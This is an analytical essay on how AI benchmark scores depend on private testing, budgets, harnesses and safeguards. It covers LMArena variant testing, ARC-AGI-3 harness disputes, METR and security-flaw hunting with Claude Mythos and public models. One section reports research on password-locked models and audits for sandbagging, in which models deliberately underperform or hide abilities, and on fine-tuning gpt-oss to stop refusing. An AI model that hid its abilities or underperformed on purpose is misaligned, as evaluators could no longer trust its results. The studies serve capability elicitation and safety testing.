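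*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena over three months, shortly before releasing Llama 4. It found 10 from Google in the same period and none from academic labs. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

LMArena and its critics disagree about how much Meta and Google could gain from this. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper puts it at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread between variants that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades to zero as new votes arrive.

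The operators' figure of 11 points is plausible for a model with that many votes. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants will, on average, score about 2.25 standard errors too high, so an excess of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. With fewer votes, the error is larger. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling the operators, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. LMArena correctly points out that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, but a developer exploits these chance differences when it publishes the best of many scores. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would initially score about 20 points too high.

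New votes gradually remove the part of a score that was due to luck, but real differences between variants remain. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. A developer that releases the higher-scoring version has probably found a better model, at least by the tastes of Arena's visitors, and LMArena argues that a benchmark should help developers do this. The argument is reasonable, but a developer with 27 candidates gets far more help than one with a single model. LMArena replies that every developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several critics, including Singh, work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and LMArena depends on developers to supply models.

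Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants privately. If a developer tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which should remove most of the boost from luck. Arena shares the results of unreleased variants only with their developer. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit how many variants each developer could test at once.

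### What outside researchers can afford

An outsider who is willing to wait can often match last year's best score cheaply. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of reaching a given score on three well-known benchmarks fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. Over the same period, the price of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can be true because new records take so much more computation. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the next record takes 100 times as many tokens, the record costs ten times as much. (The rising trend rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the exact rate is uncertain.)

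Gundlach and colleagues warn that independent and academic benchmarking is becoming prohibitively expensive, especially for agents, which are models in a harness that lets them use tools to carry out long tasks. The published figures are more mixed. Generating reports with one system for the 144 cases of *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of research assistants, cost between about $30 and $307. A full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), in which agents attempt AI research projects, can cost over $300 in API charges and about $360 more in computer time. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass over a set of software tasks involving images cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model.

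Most university groups could probably pay for one such pass, but comparing many models or repeating the runs costs far more. Repeating the $800 test 32 times would cost about $25,600 for one agent. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Epoch AI spent more than five times that total on one model's attempts at 68 conjectures. At ARC Prize's current estimate, o3-preview's larger run on 100 puzzles would cost about $456,000.

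A comparatively well-funded evaluator also has to economise. Epoch AI gives each model four runs per problem on another collection of unsolved problems, with at most a million output tokens per run (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each run would solve it in at least one of four runs only about 8% of the time.

Reported costs can be very inaccurate. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that costs listed on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard differed from standardised estimates based on token counts by a factor of up to 11.7, so token counts are a safer basis for comparison here too.

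### When further attempts stop helping

A small budget matters less if extra attempts add little. In October 2025, Epoch AI tested this by running GPT-5 through the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers 32 times, using API credits that OpenAI had donated. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The last column applies the formula above, on the false assumption that GPT-5 had the same 29% chance of solving every problem.

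| Runs | Solved at least once | If every problem had a 29% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 46% | almost 100% |

The columns diverge because GPT-5 solved some problems almost every time and others never, and extra attempts help only with the problems in between. Doubling the number of runs added 5.4 points the first time and 1.5 the last time. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50%, no matter how many runs it had.

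To check this, Epoch AI took ten of the unsolved problems and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 failed. This rules out a large number of problems that GPT-5 could solve with a few more attempts, but it may still have a very small chance of solving some of them. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, where the model has an even chance of getting each step right. It would then solve the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. If all ten problems were like this, all 1,000 attempts would still fail about 38% of the time. A developer that can afford o3-preview's 1,024 samples per problem might therefore solve some problems that GPT-5 never solved in Epoch AI's tests.

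More computation can even hurt performance. When Kapoor and colleagues ran the same 2025 models at higher and lower reasoning effort, the higher setting reduced accuracy in most cases. McFadyen and colleagues tested newer models on FrontierMath, and those did gain from a larger budget. The value of a larger budget seems to depend a good deal on the model and how it uses the extra tokens.

Epoch AI also pooled its 32 GPT-5 runs with 95 runs of other models. Together, the runs solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that repeating them all indefinitely would solve less than 70%. GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model solved. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes this to web search, which only ChatGPT Agent could use, so a useful tool apparently helped more than another 16 runs would have.

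The estimated ceiling was partly due to faulty problems. The estimate allowed for errors in about 10% of them, but in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 in the first three tiers alone. If a problem's answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong no matter how many attempts the model gets.

The ceiling also applied only to the models of October 2025. The 40.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 two months later is below the 46% that GPT-5 had solved at least once, so greater reliability could account for that whole improvement. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of Tier 4, which is harder than the three tiers for which Epoch AI had estimated the ceiling. Greater reliability on the problems that GPT-5 had solved at least once can't explain that score.

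## How much of a score comes from the harness, and who has the better one?

In Epoch AI's FrontierMath tests, web search seems to have helped ChatGPT Agent more than another 16 attempts would have. Search tools are part of the harness, as is any record the model has of its earlier steps. Customers can build almost any harness, so outsiders should be at less of a disadvantage here than with checkpoints or safeguards. But in the best-documented dispute over a harness, the developer complained that an outside tester had made its model look weak.

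The dispute concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. Each game has a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells and at least six levels. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones, mainly for a competition. ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of ten ordinary people had finished the first time they saw them.

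The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful human tester finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\; 1.15\right).$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game of six levels the first counts for 1/21 of the total and the last for 6/21. Forgetting therefore lowers a model's score considerably, because the model has to use extra actions to relearn what it knew.

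### What the official harness discarded

In the official harness, the model was told that it was playing a game, that it should try to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. OpenAI later pointed out that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record had room for at most 42 boards, while a single late level can take a person about 50 actions.

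The model was like a chess player who forgets all their analysis after each move and has only the scoresheet and a few notes. In a long game, the first pages of the scoresheet also go missing.

ARC Prize wanted a bare harness. It argues that a general intelligence shouldn't need task-specific software, and that a score from a purpose-built harness partly measures the ingenuity of the harness's builders. To illustrate this, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

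It also cites an experiment in which ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on all 25. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but stayed at 0% on BP35. ARC Prize concludes that gains on games the builders have seen don't carry over to unseen ones. The example doesn't support that conclusion well, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with. The harness seems instead to have carried over to one new game and failed on another.

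### OpenAI's two settings

On the semi-private games, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces to find where the models went wrong, and published them with *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Prompted by ARC Prize's analysis, OpenAI examined some of Sol's attempts and attributed much of the model's confusion to the harness. Sol thought at length about every action because it had to work out the game again each time.

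In July 2026 OpenAI therefore reran the 25 public games with two API settings turned on, retained reasoning and compaction (automatic summaries of a long history). OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. They raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

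The squared scoring rule makes the improvement look larger than the reduction in actions behind it. Taking 1.7 times as many actions on every level would by itself lower a model's score from 38.3% to 13.3%. Sol also finished more levels, at least in the game that OpenAI describes, so using fewer actions and finishing more levels probably both contributed. OpenAI reports the score only for the two settings together, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

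An outsider could have found the problem, since ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* points to the harness's public code and explains how to run it on games with one's own API keys. But OpenAI knew that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, which outsiders could only guess. Developers may often have this kind of advantage. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that developers reportedly optimise some models for particular harnesses during training.

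ARC Prize first responded that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Its co-founder François Chollet then softened that position, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general API settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He said different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but he would accept them if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. He added that ARC Prize had repeatedly discussed with OpenAI how to test its models, especially the use of compaction.

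The headline comparison in that article is invalid because the two scores come from different sets of games. Sol's 38.3% is from the public games, and the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is from the semi-private ones. Sol itself scored differently on the two sets in the official harness, with 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. In the minimal Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own memory-management features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort.

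| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

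Astra did better with the adapter and its reasoning switched off than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter also made it cost less at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, including public games, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. At maximum effort with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels.

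The strangest figure is Astra's 35.2% in the Standard harness with reasoning off, which is twice its score at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain it. With no private reasoning, Astra may have reasoned in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. That would fit OpenAI's diagnosis, but ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once, and a single run is weak evidence.

For the same reason, the differences of a point or two among the adapter scores may well be due to chance. OpenAI still publicised the highest one. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort, while the published post gave 99.99%.

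Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW made the same comparison but later corrected it, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the difference between the models accounts for 55 points. Changing the harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The harness doesn't contribute a fixed share of the score, though. The same two features took Sol to only 38.3% on the public games, so they helped each model use the abilities it had, and Astra had more abilities to use.

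Each of the twelve runs cost more than $10,000, the maximum ARC Prize sets for a semi-private run in its current testing policy. Together they cost about $358,500. Repeating even the cheapest one would require over $17,000 and access to the semi-private games, which is harder to get than the money.

By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, which lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. Anyone comparing two rows should first find out which harness produced each score.

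### Reasoning that outsiders can use but not read

The adapter lets Astra use its private reasoning from earlier turns. The tester's software sends the ID of the previous response through OpenAI's Responses API, which makes the earlier reasoning available to the model on the next turn. Any API customer can do this, not just OpenAI. But ARC Prize doesn't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, which it describes as an "opaque reasoning state".

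In the Standard harness, by contrast, whatever Astra carries forward is in its notes, which ARC Prize could read. Astra used them to record objects, coordinates and plans in a terse shorthand it had made up for the game, with entries such as "retract10 to2". Notes like these are some evidence that the model was working out the rules. When the reasoning is hidden, a tester has less evidence of whether the model worked out a game or recognised something from its training. Chollet and his co-authors could tell that Gemini 3 Deep Think knew ARC's colour code only because they could see some of its reasoning. Hidden reasoning also makes it hard to tell whether a later change in the score comes from the model or from a change in how the developer's servers store and summarise its reasoning.

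OpenAI defends the adapter by saying that it trains its models this way and customers use them this way. ARC Prize argues that using the same Standard harness for everybody allows comparisons between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it.

OpenAI has the stronger argument on whether a harness should keep a model's reasoning between actions. ARC Prize says it tries to give people and models the same test, and it treats results with code tools separately because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. But those testers could remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so a harness that deletes the model's reasoning after each action imposes a handicap that no person in the study faced. ARC Prize is still right that comparing companies is harder when each has its own adapter, although an identical interface can also put one company's models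 at a greater disadvantage than another's. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses with separate labels.

### Harnesses built by outsiders

Outsiders had already used their own software to improve on commercial models' results on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues describe the defining theme of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to each puzzle using feedback. Johan Land's system, built around commercial models, reached 72.9% in February 2026. Five months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the same benchmark without an agent harness. This is the pattern ARC Prize expects for good harness ideas in general, with outsiders inventing them and developers then building them into the product behind the API.

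Outsiders have got much higher scores from older models on ARC-AGI-3 than the official harness did. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Duke University that writes every board, action and outcome to a text file. The model searches this file with code, so it can look up any earlier move without keeping the whole game in its context. The instructions are about 30 lines long.

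| Model | Official harness, semi-private games | Outside harness, public games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 42.4% (PRO-LONG) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 41.2% (PRO-LONG) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% (Strands Agents), 100% (NVIDIA) |

Each row compares different games, often at different levels of reasoning effort, so the gaps don't measure the harness alone. The experiments within *PRO-LONG* are a better guide because they keep the games and the model the same. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% with text search as well, 38.3% with Python added and 41.2% when it could also write and edit files. Fox and colleagues built the Duke harness on the developers' own coding agents, so it is partly OpenAI's work. In Codex without the log, GPT-5.5 already scored 24.0%, over half of that 41.2%.

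With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and a limit of 2,000 actions per game, PRO-LONG scored 94.6% for $1,500. After Fox and colleagues reran some of the games and kept the better attempt at each, it reached 97.4% for $1,750 in total. That score is an average over 25 games, so Fable 5 lost 65 percentage points in all and must have scored at least 35% on BP35, a game on which Opus 4.6 had scored nothing in ARC Prize's test of the Duke harness. The log also helped on NetHack, a long dungeon game unrelated to ARC, which suggests that PRO-LONG is useful beyond one benchmark. Over five episodes, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

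Strands Agents, which publishes open-source software for building agents, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 5 completed every level in its harness, and compares this with the official score of 30.16%. The post mentions 734 scripts "across 25 games", which is the size of the public set, whereas the official score comes from the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize also tested Opus 5 only at high effort, because it had little time before the release.

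The post describes the harness as the one customers ship every day, but the code it prints includes tools named after PRO-LONG and instructions for writing ARC-AGI-3 actions, so the harness is a general toolkit with additions for this benchmark. The post shows where the code assembles the system prompt but not the prompt itself, so ruling out hints about the games requires reading the repository. The post also omits the cost and the number of attempts. But the code is public, so anyone who can pay for the runs can easily test the claim.

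NVIDIA is more careful about a similar result. Its AVO system, which it first used to speed up code for graphics chips, completed all 183 public levels with Opus 5 in 6,624 actions. Another harness, VISTA, had completed them with the same model in 7,542 actions. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference between 30% and 100% to AVO, because the reasoning setting and the whole test setup also differed.

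These results make it fairly safe to say that Opus 5 can finish the public games in a suitable harness. They don't show that it can finish unfamiliar games, because the public games had been online for four months when Anthropic released Opus 5 and may have been in its training data.

ARC Prize has given contradictory accounts of how the two sets compare. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* called the public games materially easier than the private ones. ARC Prize now says in its policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's scores fit the April account. Nobody can sensibly convert a public score into a semi-private one while it is unclear which set is harder.

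Running the outside harnesses on the semi-private games would settle much of this, but only ARC Prize can do it. It selects a few outside systems to verify, which must be open source, finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize tried Astra in PRO-LONG, where the model wrote maze solvers and other small programs for each game, but reported no score.

### METR's comparison

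METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has faced a complaint similar to OpenAI's about ARC Prize, that its harness is worse than what people use in practice. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. An online essay, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, called METR's harness "almost certainly worse" than Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and argued that METR's chart was therefore missing much of the progress programmers had seen in 2025.

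METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two harnesses with METR's defaults, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts and then looks at the result. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose and rate each action. METR ran Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex, then resampled the results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything METR's harness was better for GPT-5, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

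The test was reasonably careful. METR read transcripts of the tasks where the developers' agents did much worse, and rescored correct answers that its software had rejected over stray spaces and line breaks. It also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget, which barely changed the result. But preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR was comparing each developer's harness with the stronger of its own two for that model. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might have made better use of Codex.

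METR's unattended tests may also have put Claude Code and Codex at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. A programmer who checks the work every few minutes could get more from these products than the tests show, so the essay may be right about programmers' experience even though it was wrong about the measurement. Both models are old by now, and METR expects to repeat the comparison as new ones appear.

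### When the harness favours the developer

METR found little difference between harnesses that all let the model use tools and keep track of its work. The strong harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 also got similar scores. With 500 actions per game, Fox and colleagues got 41.2% from GPT-5.5, while WorldModeler, a rival harness with about 600 lines of instructions, got 45.1%. With Opus 4.6, Fox and colleagues got 42.4%, while Arcgentica, which splits the work among several agents, got 39.0%. The very large gaps all involve the bare official harness. Giving a model memory and tools it lacked can greatly raise its score, and further refinement seems to add much less.

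A developer therefore has the advantage when an outside test removes something its models learned to rely on in training, because it is better placed to notice the problem and can read their private reasoning to find out what went wrong. It also has the advantage when it keeps a good harness to itself, as OpenAI apparently did with its higher FrontierMath scores, because outsiders can't tell how much the harness contributed.

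Most of this advantage disappears once outside researchers can buy the useful features. A university group got nearly every point on the public games with a short prompt and computing credits that ARC Prize had helped to provide. Others could then copy the approach. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 with a small open model that plays by writing Python, much like the Duke harness.

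*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* points out that developers also update their harnesses far more often than they retrain their models, and that an update can change an agent's tools, its memory or when it ends a task. A tester who records the model's version but not the harness's may therefore be unable to repeat the result a few months later.

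## What do fine-tuning and safeguards hide from outside testers?

A better harness doesn't help much if the model refuses to do the task. If a released model answers none of 100 computer security questions correctly, it may lack the knowledge, its refusals or filters may be blocking the answers, or it may have the knowledge but do badly because it was never trained on questions of this kind.

Refusals are usually easy to spot, and a careful tester can treat them as missing answers, like the puzzles that the released o3 left unanswered at high effort. A model that refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right could score anywhere from 45% to 85% without refusals. If it refuses all 100, testers can't learn from the test what it knows. A lack of practice on a task is harder to detect, because outside testers can't distinguish it from inability. A developer can check by training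 the model on the task, as OpenAI did when it trained o3-preview on ARC puzzles.

### Models with a locked ability

To measure how well fine-tuning uncovers a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked models on examples of good work to try to recover the good answers without the password.

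| Task | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated | Examples needed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion parameters | Pythia, 1 billion | often one for most of it | close to the score with the password |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek Math, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | often one for most of it | close to the score with the password |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | a few | well short of it |
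| Multiple-choice exams | Mistral, 7 billion | Pythia, 7 billion | a few hundred | close to the score with the password |

One example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. In a fifth, much simpler task, the models had to apply a chain of small functions to four digits. There, models locked from the start of their training could also be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many examples.

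The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Locked models trained on a mediocre model's answers did better than that model but often stayed far below their own best, however many answers they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 published by Anthropic, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. When they had no good examples and could only mark the model's attempts right or wrong, training still recovered most of the ability in coding. It worked poorly in maths, because the locked model was imitating a one-billion-parameter model so bad at the subject that the imitator rarely produced a good solution to reward. Evaluators could face the same problem with any ability that no human expert can demonstrate.

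Later studies, including *The Elicitation Game* (2025), compared prompting and training as ways to recover abilities deliberately hidden in other models. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), this earlier work found that either method easily removed password locks, though that may only mean that the locks were weak. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of testers examined ten models for deliberate underperformance and also had success with training. The paper warns, however, that a model underperforming because of its own goals might be harder to unlock than one with a password. Fine-tuning is still the best method anyone has demonstrated for recovering hidden abilities, but most customers of the leading models can't use it freely.

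### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters (or weights) anyone can download. Because downloaders can remove its safeguards, OpenAI tried to find out before the release how dangerous the model could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and further versions to be as good as possible at biology and computer security.

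On one biology test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it always refused to answer. The retrained model scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%. An outsider who could test only the released model would have learned how often it refused, but nothing about its ability in biology.

The safeguards hid nothing in the computer security tests, because the original model never refused to take them. Extra training raised its score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. No model in the comparison completed any simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon on promising approaches.

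The retrained model mostly scored below OpenAI's o3. It beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and lost on the other three, while in tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio the two scored about the same. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, which customers couldn't get. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded gpt-oss didn't reach the "High" risk level in either field, even after this training.

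OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues concede that they may have underestimated the model's maximum capability, since they used simple harnesses and fairly small training sets. They also didn't retrain the rival open models they compared it with, so those may be more capable than the comparison suggests. But this is one of the few developer tests of its kind that outsiders can try to improve on, because they have the weights too.

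### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to the whole of Claude Mythos Preview, so most security researchers couldn't query it at all. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it to selected companies and open-source developers through its Project Glasswing programme. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* puts the number of organisations at eleven.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They believe they have found thousands more serious flaws that have yet to be disclosed.

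The harness was simple. It ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in an isolated container with the software and its source code, and the prompt amounted to a request to find a security flaw. Mythos first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, and each agent started from a different file. A final agent discarded reports that were wrong or trivial. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total.

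Testing on unknown flaws avoids the problem of memorisation, because the model can't have read about a flaw that nobody has reported. But over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic couldn't responsibly publish them. For some, it instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code to check that the text hasn't changed. A match would prove that Anthropic had written the document by April, but not that the flaw is real or that Mythos found it unaided.

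Carlini and colleagues add that hired experts reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that the public has seen only a "highlight reel" and doesn't know how often Mythos flagged sound code. The objection is fair, because Anthropic had already filtered those 198 reports, so the experts' agreement can't show how often Mythos raised false alarms before the filtering.

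### Looking for the same flaws with public models

Since outsiders couldn't test Mythos, they tested other models on the few flaws that Anthropic had described in full. Success would show that finding these flaws didn't require Mythos, contrary to part of Anthropic's case for restricting it, but it would not show that Mythos was weak.

Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, ran the first test. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he cut out the faulty function from each program and showed it to eight small or cheap models, often with a hint about what to consider. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, found a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model worked out the whole problem.

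Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, replied to the Mythos announcement ten days later with *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five public models eight attempts each, first with the whole file and then with only the faulty function. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* told the model which file to inspect but had it divide the file into parts, then sent a separate agent to inspect each part. Fort's *System Over Model* tested a scanner that reads whole files, using general instructions about common memory errors and several rounds of checking.

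| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | the faulty function, with context | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep | the faulty function | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every attempt | Opus 4.6 in full in 1 of 8 attempts |
| Semgrep | the whole file | GPT-5.4 partly right in 2 of 8 attempts | no fully correct answer |
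| Vidoc Security | the file, which the model split up | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 3 of 3 each | Opus 4.6, 3 of 3; GPT-5.4, 0 of 3 |
| Fort, second test | the whole file, with general instructions | 13 of 18 runs over six models | not reported |

Showing the model where to look clearly helps a great deal. But Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's attempts without being shown the right lines, and missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. The difference is probably due to the harness. Semgrep used a naive prompt, while Vidoc's agents each focused on a small part of the file and could look up the rest of the code. The failures in Semgrep's tests are therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.6 can't find the flaw.

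However, Vidoc started from the right file, which an ordinary search has to find first. It says scanning a file cost less than $30. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the system, has about 35,000 files, so scanning them all could cost up to about $1 million, though a sensible searcher would rank the files first, as Anthropic did. Vidoc got only partial results on two other flaws from Anthropic's account, in the programs FFmpeg and wolfSSL, and didn't say how many false alarms its agents raised.

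### Models that flag everything

False alarms were the main weakness of Fort's first test. A reader gave one of his models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18.

A warning is informative only to the extent that it comes more often for faulty code than for sound code. It multiplies the odds that the code is faulty by

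$$\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{flaw})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{no flaw})} \approx \frac{18/18}{12/18} = 1.5.$$

Three of the models flagged both versions every time, giving a ratio of 1, so their success on the faulty code was no evidence that they could tell the two versions apart. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model got both versions right in every run.

Fort's scanner did much better. It reported the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the faulty file and 1 of 18 on the repaired one. Even so, if one file in a thousand had such a flaw, only about one warning in 80 would be correct. The 1 in 18 also leaves out false reports of other flaws. When the blogger clearbluejar ran the scanner with models on a local machine, it found the flaw only on a second try, along with 30 false alarms. Adding a check for whether an attacker could reach the code cut the false alarms to five.

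Fort also ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel without telling it where to look. It produced hundreds of candidate flaws, and Fort used stronger coding assistants to help review the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one previously unfixed bug. All the work for the article cost under $100 in API fees. This is the best evidence from the outsiders that cheap models can find real flaws unguided. However, a commenter on the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objected that the scanner had rediscovered the simpler FreeBSD flaw but not the OpenBSD one.

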